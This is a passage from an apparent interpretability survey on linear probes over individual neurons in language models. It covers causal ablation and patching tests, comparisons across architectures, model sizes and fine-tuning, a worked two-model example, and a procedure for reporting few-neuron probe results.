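Interventions in larger models often affect a probe more than they affect the model's output. For a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the units of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing units that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for units on the probe's list alone and 1% for random units.

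Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper separation using transcoder units in Gemma-2-2B. When they removed the units that contributed only to a toxicity probe's score, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the model's most likely next token never changed. When they removed the units that contributed only to the next token, that token changed every time, but the average score fell only to 101.8. Some separation was likely because they chose units that contributed to only one of the two results. The next token may also have little to do with toxicity, for example when the text merely quotes an insult. A fairer test of whether the model uses the property would measure an output that should depend on it, such as the model's answer when asked whether the text is toxic.

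Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, used an output of that kind. They took 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each measuring one of five traits, such as extraversion. They ranked MLP units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by how well each unit's value just before the nonlinearity, taken alone, distinguished the statements for a trait from the others. They then raised the top 30% of units for a target trait to very high values and lowered those for the original trait to very low ones.

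At layer 16, where the probe was most accurate, this switched the probe's reading to the target in more than 80% of cases for some traits. Raising only the target's units rarely changed the reading to a third trait. Lowering only the original trait's units mostly spread the readings across the other traits.

The model output a single token naming the trait, so the study doesn't show how free text would change. Even when Harada and Hamada intervened on 30% of the units in the whole model, at most about half of the answers switched to the target, and for some traits many switched to a third trait instead. When they changed units only at layer 16, almost none switched to the target. The MLP writes directly into the residual stream that the probe reads, but the answer also depends on later layers, which may use other evidence. The study didn't include a comparison with random units, and 30% of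 one layer is about 4,300 units, so the results don't show whether a few neurons control either the probe or the answer.

A few neurons can sometimes control an output precisely. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Setting the final-layer neuron or neurons for one of these cells to their average value lowered the probability of that cell's correct digit by 0.59. The model's score for the other cell's digit hardly changed, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model's predictions in general.

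### Patching or zeroing the top *k* neurons

A researcher can also plot the causal effect against *k*, as with probe accuracy. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, did this for a network that reconstructs speech from electrodes in one person's brain. The person spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently or imagined saying them. Maghsoudi and Mishra patched neurons from one condition into another and measured how well the reconstruction matched the true sound.

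No single neuron made much difference. When they ranked neurons by their individual effects and patched the top *k* together, the match improved at first and then got worse as *k* grew. Where patching helped, the match peaked at a larger *k* in the network's early convolutional layer than in its later recurrent layers. They conclude that causal contributions are spread more widely in the convolutional layer.

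The shape of these curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the neurons are ranked from most to least helpful, which makes a decline at large *k* likely if some neurons are harmful when patched alone. Some of the study's scores are also hard to reconcile. Patching a whole layer from spoken into imagined speech should reproduce the network's output for spoken speech, which scored 0.752, but the reported score for the patched layer is 0.954.

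Ma and colleagues compared top-ranked with random neurons in their seven multimodal models, mainly by zeroing them. At the token for the added option, they ranked residual-stream coordinates and MLP neurons by how differently they responded to a spatial word and to an irrelevant one such as "violin". In InternVL2-1B, zeroing the top 100 of 896 coordinates at layer 5 raised accuracy from zero to above 80%, as did zeroing the top 200 of 4,864 MLP neurons at layer 12. Across the seven models, accuracy was higher after zeroing the top 100 than after zeroing 100 random ones, by 15–88 points for coordinates and 15–75 points for MLP neurons. The advantage disappeared as the number zeroed approached the full layer, where the top-ranked and random sets become the same.

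True patching of 500 selected MLP neurons at layer 12 of InternVL2-1B restored 42% of the lost preference for the right answer, compared with 6% for 500 random neurons. This test used different questions from those used to rank the neurons.

These neurons carry information about the misleading word, not about the true relation, which the probe read with 99.8% accuracy. The experiment shows that a fairly small set of neurons contributes to the error, but it doesn't show how widely the true relation is spread across neurons. Zeroing every coordinate at the added word's token no longer helped after layer 13 of InternVL2-1B, because the word's influence had already passed to the last token. An ablation can therefore have no effect because it is applied at too late a layer.

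### Combining the gap with a causal result

The table shows which conclusion each combination of accuracy gap and causal result supports. These conclusions assume that the whole-layer probe is accurate, that the few-neuron scores come from newly trained probes, and that random sets of neurons or random directions were tested for comparison.

| Accuracy gap | Causal result | What the combination supports |
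|---|---|---|
| Small | Ablating the few neurons changes the relevant output far more than ablating random ones | The model relies on information in those neurons |
| Small | Ablating them does nothing, but shifting or patching them changes the property in the output | The model can use those neurons, but others carry the same information or take over |
| Small | Ablating, shifting and patching them all do nothing | The neurons are readable, but there is no sign that the model uses them for this output |
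| Large | Ablating a few neurons does little, but deleting every direction a linear probe can read does much more harm than deleting random directions | The model relies on information spread over many neurons |
| Large | Changing a few neurons has a strong effect on the property in the output and little effect on anything else | A few neurons matter to the model, although they don't predict the property well on their own or the ranking for the probe missed them |
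| Large | Even deleting every direction a linear probe can read does nothing | The model doesn't need the linearly readable information in this layer for this output |

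## Comparing models

If the gap between whole-layer and few-neuron probe accuracy is 25 points in one language model and 17 in another, the second model may hold the property in fewer neurons, or the difference may only reflect a wider layer, a weaker whole-layer probe or a neuron ranking that suits one model better. Researchers have found differences between architectures, model sizes and stages of training, but most published numbers depend on at least one of these three factors.

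### Architectures

In their 2020 study of 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed about ten coordinates to read a property from fastText and 35 from multilingual BERT. Information was more concentrated in fastText for almost all the languages except the Indic ones, where BERT's two best coordinates held more information than fastText's. With fifty coordinates, BERT also held more information than fastText about animacy, gender and number.

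The two figures are closer as shares of the vector. Ten of fastText's 300 coordinates is 3.3%, and 35 of BERT's 768 is 4.6%. BERT's vector for a word also changes with context, unlike fastText's. This variation acts as noise, so a probe may need more BERT coordinates to average it out, even if BERT spreads the property no more widely. Context also adds information. "Make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but fastText gives it the same vector in both, so no probe on fastText can tell them apart.

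The same year, Durrani and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders), ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. The table repeats the counts given earlier for BERT, which came from newly trained probes on neurons pooled across all layers, and adds those for the other three models.

| Neurons needed | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
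| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |
| All neurons | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

ELMo needs the fewest neurons for three of the four tasks, but it needs the largest share of its network for two tasks and ties for the largest share in the other two. Durrani and colleagues saw no correlation between the number of neurons needed and model size. The counts are coarse, though, because each step of the search added 1% of the network, which is about 100 neurons in BERT and XLNet but 31 in ELMo. BERT and XLNet could therefore differ by nearly 100 neurons where their counts are identical.

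XLNet's list of important neurons for a single tag, such as "adjective", was much shorter than BERT's, but the two models used about the same number of distinct neurons across all tags. XLNet's lists must therefore overlap less. For example, ten tags with 40 neurons each use 400 distinct neurons if the lists don't overlap, and ten tags with 100 neurons each also use 400 if each neuron serves 2.5 tags on average. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to single properties than BERT's.

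Comparing total counts would miss this difference, but a yes-or-no probe for one tag might reveal it, because a small *k* could cover XLNet's short list but not BERT's long one. The evidence is indirect because the lists come from the weights of a penalised probe. A stronger L1 penalty would also shorten every list, and the best penalties found by the search may differ between the two models.

### Model size

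In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of model size by reducing *k*, the number of neurons a probe can use, step by step from 256 to 1 in their seven Pythia models. On average, probes with few MLP neurons did better in larger models. The trend was clear for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. Accuracy hardly changed with size for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest encoding.

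One of two suggested reasons why model size affects some features more than others is the "quantization" model of scaling, in which networks learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves their predictions, and larger networks learn more of them. Even a small model has learned parts of speech, so extra size changes little there. Some facts about people get their own neuron only once the model is large enough.

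The other reason, neuron splitting, has the opposite effect. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might instead have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. A one-neuron probe for "all capitals" would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capitals. In the larger model, "all capitals" is a union of narrower features, as described earlier, so a label that suits a small model may be too broad for a large one.

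A larger model may also contain a more accurate neuron simply because it has more neurons, even if it organises its features in the same way. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the largest has about 524,000. If each neuron's separation between the two classes were a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both models, the best neuron would typically be about 84% accurate in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

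The shortlist was limited to 1,024 neurons per layer, which is a much smaller share of each layer in the larger models, so it was more likely to leave out useful neurons there. This could hide some of the effect of model size.

The 2026 results from Shabalin and Piotrowski described earlier show little sign that larger models concentrate a property in fewer neurons. Gemma 3 4B led Gemma 3 1B by about 0.02 AUC both with one MLP neuron and with 16, so its first neuron was better, but the next fifteen added nearly as much as in the smaller model. Two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend, and there was no whole-layer probe, so the models' gaps between whole-layer and few-neuron accuracy can't be compared.

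The same study found that in larger Gemma 3 models, a larger share of transcoder units were near-copies of single neurons. Two-thirds of the way through the network, the share rose from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise to the growing ratio of neurons to transcoder units, since the transcoders all had about 262,000 units while the number of neurons per layer rose from 6,912 to 21,504. The rise therefore may not mean that single neurons matter more in larger models. But the ratio only tripled while the share rose sixfold, so it may not explain the whole rise.

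### Fine-tuning

Further training on a specific task (fine-tuning) can change how a model represents a property without changing the accuracy gap. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained differently. They fine-tuned each model on six language-understanding tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They then ranked the neurons (here, residual-stream coordinates) of all layers for part of speech and probed the top and bottom 5%, about 500 neurons each. The ranges in the table cover the six tasks.

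| Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5%, before fine-tuning | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Top 5%, after | 95.8–96.0 | 95.4–95.8 | 94.7–95.2 |
| Bottom 5%, before | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 5%, after | 93.9–94.8 | 60.4–91.9 | 10.3–88.1 |

Before fine-tuning, even the 500 lowest-ranked neurons were nearly as informative as the best 500. The much lower score for BERT's bottom neurons in the 2020 study came from a masked probe, whereas the 94.9% almost certainly comes from a new probe trained on the bottom neurons. After fine-tuning, the best neurons were still informative in all three models, but the bottom neurons lost much of their information in RoBERTa and XLNet and hardly any in BERT. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the information less redundant in RoBERTa and XLNet.

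A comparison of the full probe with the top 500 neurons would have missed this, because the top neurons' scores changed by less than two points. But the bottom neurons' scores don't show where the redundancy disappeared. In whole-layer probes on the same models, part-of-speech accuracy began to fall at about layer 9 in BERT and layer 5 in RoBERTa and XLNet. The loss in the upper layers exceeded 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. The lowest-ranked neurons of the pooled network may be those of the upper layers, which had lost the property. In that case, the lower layers could be as redundant as before. Ranking and probing the neurons of each layer separately would settle this.

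Evidence about current models comes mostly from whole-layer probes. Li and Subramani's 2025 study included the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For both dictionary form and inflection, accuracy changed with depth in a similar way in the two versions. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave the whole-layer scores for these properties largely intact, but the BERT-era results show that such scores can miss a change among the neurons. Wang and colleagues did compare selected with random coordinates, but only in base models, because they wanted to compare their probes with the probabilities that models assign to sentences, which instruction tuning alters.

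### What makes two gaps incomparable

**Width.** Ten neurons make up a different fraction of the layer in each model, and the fraction also differs between the residual stream and the MLP of the same block. In Gemma 3 1B, they are 0.9% of the 1,152 residual-stream coordinates but 0.14% of the 6,912 MLP neurons. The MLP is six times as wide as the residual stream in that model and three times as wide in Qwen 3 8B, so switching between the two kinds of neuron changes the fraction more in Gemma than in Qwen. As explained earlier, results for the two kinds aren't interchangeable in any case.

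Some recent models have no single obvious width. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, a layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a shared expert with 2,112 neurons and 128 other experts with 704 each, for a total of 92,224. Eight experts are active per token, so fewer than a tenth of these neurons process any one token. The extra neurons seem to make a difference. When Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best neuron for a word pair, the text that activated it most contained that pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with almost none in the ordinary models they tested.

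Comparing models at a fixed fraction of their neurons, instead of a fixed *k*, can also be unfair. At the smallest fraction Wang and colleagues used, for example, the probe was given about four times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest. A fixed fraction gives the larger model an unnecessary advantage if one neuron is enough to read the property, while a fixed *k* puts it at a disadvantage if the property is spread evenly over the layer. Which comparison is fair therefore depends on how the model encodes the property, which is what the comparison is meant to find out. Plotting accuracy against both *k* and the fraction avoids having to choose.

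The gap between whole-layer and few-neuron accuracy can't be much larger than the margin by which the whole-layer probe beats chance, so it tends to be small when the property is hard to read from the layer. The whole-layer score also depends on how well the probe suits each model. In Derogar Odolou and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment, Qwen's final layer scored lowest of the three models with a linear probe and highest with a small neural network, and any gap measured from these scores would have changed with the probe.

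A property may be easiest to read near the middle of one model and near the end of another, so comparing both at their final layers can favour the second. Comparing each model at its best layer is usually fairer, provided that layer is chosen using only training data. Pooling all layers makes a property look more redundant, as explained earlier. The effect is larger in a 32-layer model than in three-layer ELMo, even if each layer holds the property in the same way.

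Two models can split the same word differently. For example, one might have a single token for "jumped" while another splits it into "jump" and "ed". For words with several tokens, Li and Subramani probed the vector of the last one. In the second model that is "ed", which is almost enough by itself to identify the tense. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of a word's tokens, which mixes the ending with the stem. A difference in probe accuracy between two models could therefore come from either their tokenisers or their neurons.

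Chat models add text between the user's question and the answer, and this text differs from model to model. Derogar Odolou and colleagues probed the last token of this added text, not the last token of the question. The token position can affect which neurons look informative. Vankadaru and colleagues selected the 50 best MLP neurons at different token positions in each of four models. The sets overlapped by only 0.4–3.2%, although the overall pattern of activity across the top 500 neurons was similar.

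Every model has the same labels if the property is a fact about the text, such as the tense of a verb, but each has its own if the property is a fact about the model's answer. In the study by Vankadaru and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 21% of the medical questions and PMC-LLaMA on 57%, so the Llama probe had to pick out a smaller and probably different set of questions. Giving both probes the same number of examples of each class would remove the difference in frequency, but not any difference in which questions they had to recognize.

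**Ranking and preprocessing.** The same method may not work equally well on both models. Derogar Odolou and colleagues tried three versions of their neuron score on a dataset of factual statements, each with matching inputs for the probe. The version they adopted gave an AUC of 0.825 in Mistral and 0.738 in Qwen, while another gave 0.779 and 0.732. Mistral's lead was 0.087 with the adopted version and 0.047 with the other, because the choice of version affected Mistral's AUC much more than Qwen's.

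Rescaling the activations can matter even more. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens compared the layers at which 16 categories of prompt became readable in four instruction-tuned models. The main analysis rescaled the activations to a common mean and spread. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.287 with rankings from the raw activations, and at 0.101 with rankings from vectors rescaled to the same length. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable early, midway or late. The dataset had 215 prompts, so some of the disagreement could be noise.

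Models also differ in how unevenly their coordinates vary. Li and Subramani found that one or two directions account for nearly all the variance in the middle layers of some models but not others. A method that depends on scale, such as comparing raw differences between class averages, could rank neurons very poorly in the first group and well in the second.

### Two models, worked through

Suppose the classes are equally common, and both probes use the same kind of neuron at each model's best layer. Model A's layer has 768 neurons. Its whole-layer probe is 95% accurate and its ten-neuron probe is 70% accurate. Model B's layer has 4,096 neurons, and the corresponding accuracies are 85% and 68%. The table uses the Gaussian model from earlier to convert accuracy to *D*², the scale on which the contributions of independent neurons add up.

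| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 25 points | 17 points |
| Retained share | 44% | 51% |
| *D*² of the whole layer | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| *D*² of the ten neurons | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Ten neurons' share of *D*² | 10% | 20% |
| Ten neurons' share of the layer's width | 1.3% | 0.24% |

The gap between whole-layer and ten-neuron accuracy is eight points smaller in model B than in model A because B's whole layer is ten points less accurate than A's, while its ten neurons are only two points less accurate. For a small monitor that needs little compute, ten neurons from model A would work marginally better.

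The models differ more on the *D*² scale than on retained share, which is 44% and 51%. On the *D*² scale, B's ten neurons hold twice as large a share of the layer's signal as A's do, and they make up a much smaller part of the layer. An average neuron in A would hold 1/768 of the signal. The ten selected neurons each hold about eight times the average in A and more than 80 times the average in B.

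Part of that difference comes from width alone, because the best ten of 4,096 neurons will stand out more than the best ten of 768 even if the axes are arbitrary. A random rotation makes the axes arbitrary, which gives a baseline for each width. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, the ten best coordinates of a randomly rotated layer hold about 10% of *D*² at width 768 and 2.7% at width 4,096. Ten-neuron probes on the rotated layers would be about 70% accurate in A and 57% in B.

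Model A's real score is also 70%, so its neurons are no better than random axes for reading this property. Model B's score is 11 points above its rotated baseline, which suggests that training has concentrated some of the property in particular neurons. The gap and the retained share could not have shown this.

The conclusion still depends on the whole-layer scores. A probe with 4,096 weights overfits more easily than one with 768, so B's score of 85% may be too low. If a better penalty raised that score to 90%, B's gap would grow to 22 points and its retained share would fall to 45%, almost the same as A's. Its ten neurons' share of *D*² would drop from 20% to 13%. Those neurons would still do better than random axes, since the rotated score would rise only to about 58%.

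If both probes received the same fraction of their layer, B's would get 53 neurons instead of ten. From the two accuracies, we can infer only that, with good training data, those 53 should reach between 68% and 85%, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 17 points. Narrowing that range requires plotting accuracy over many values of *k*.

### A reporting procedure

The following procedure makes it possible to tell most of these explanations apart.

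1. Use the same texts and labels for every model, and state which vector and which token the probe reads. For words that models split differently, repeat the analysis on words that every model keeps whole.
2. Rescale each neuron to the same spread, using the training data only. Choose the layer and the penalties there too, separately for each model and each value of *k*. Report the whole-layer accuracy and the chance level next to every gap.
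3. Rank the neurons with the same method in every model, without a shortlist that covers a larger part of the layer in one model than in another. Train a new probe for each set. Repeat everything with a second ranking method, and treat a difference between models that appears with only one of them as unproven.
4. Plot accuracy for *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole layer, once against *k* and once against *k* as a fraction of the width.
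5. Report the smallest *k* that reaches 90% of the whole layer's accuracy above chance.
6. Add curves for random sets of neurons and for the best neurons after a random rotation, with many draws of each.
7. Repeat the selection with different training samples and random seeds, and report how much the scores and the selected sets vary.

The figure in step 5 is easier to interpret than a gap at an arbitrary *k*, but neither is perfectly comparable between models. In the example, the target is 90.5% for model A and 81.5% for model B. Because accuracy flattens near 100%, A reaches its target with 63% of its *D*², while B needs 75%. Also reporting the *k* that reaches a fixed share of *D*² would show whether this difference affects the result.

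Of the two baselines in step 6, the random sets test for redundancy, and the rotated layer tests whether the model's own neurons are better than arbitrary axes. A model can easily beat the random sets but only match the rotated layer, as model A does.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* is a useful example of step 7. It repeated its lasso selection 15 times for each of six text generators and compared every pair of runs. The selected sets overlapped by 67–76% on average, depending on the generator, against less than 1% expected by chance. Between 45 and 62 neurons appeared in at least 12 of the 15 runs. Probes on these stable neurons alone were 86.5–97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5–98.8% for the main probes. These results show how reproducible the selection is and how much accuracy the less stable neurons add.

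Repeating the selection doesn't account for differences between training runs of the model itself. Two copies of BERT trained from different random weights could also differ in their gaps, so comparing one BERT with one XLNet can't show whether the architecture or the particular run is responsible. If several trained copies exist, the difference between architectures should be compared with the spread among those copies. Most large models have only one trained copy, so the result applies only to the two models compared, not to their architectures in general.
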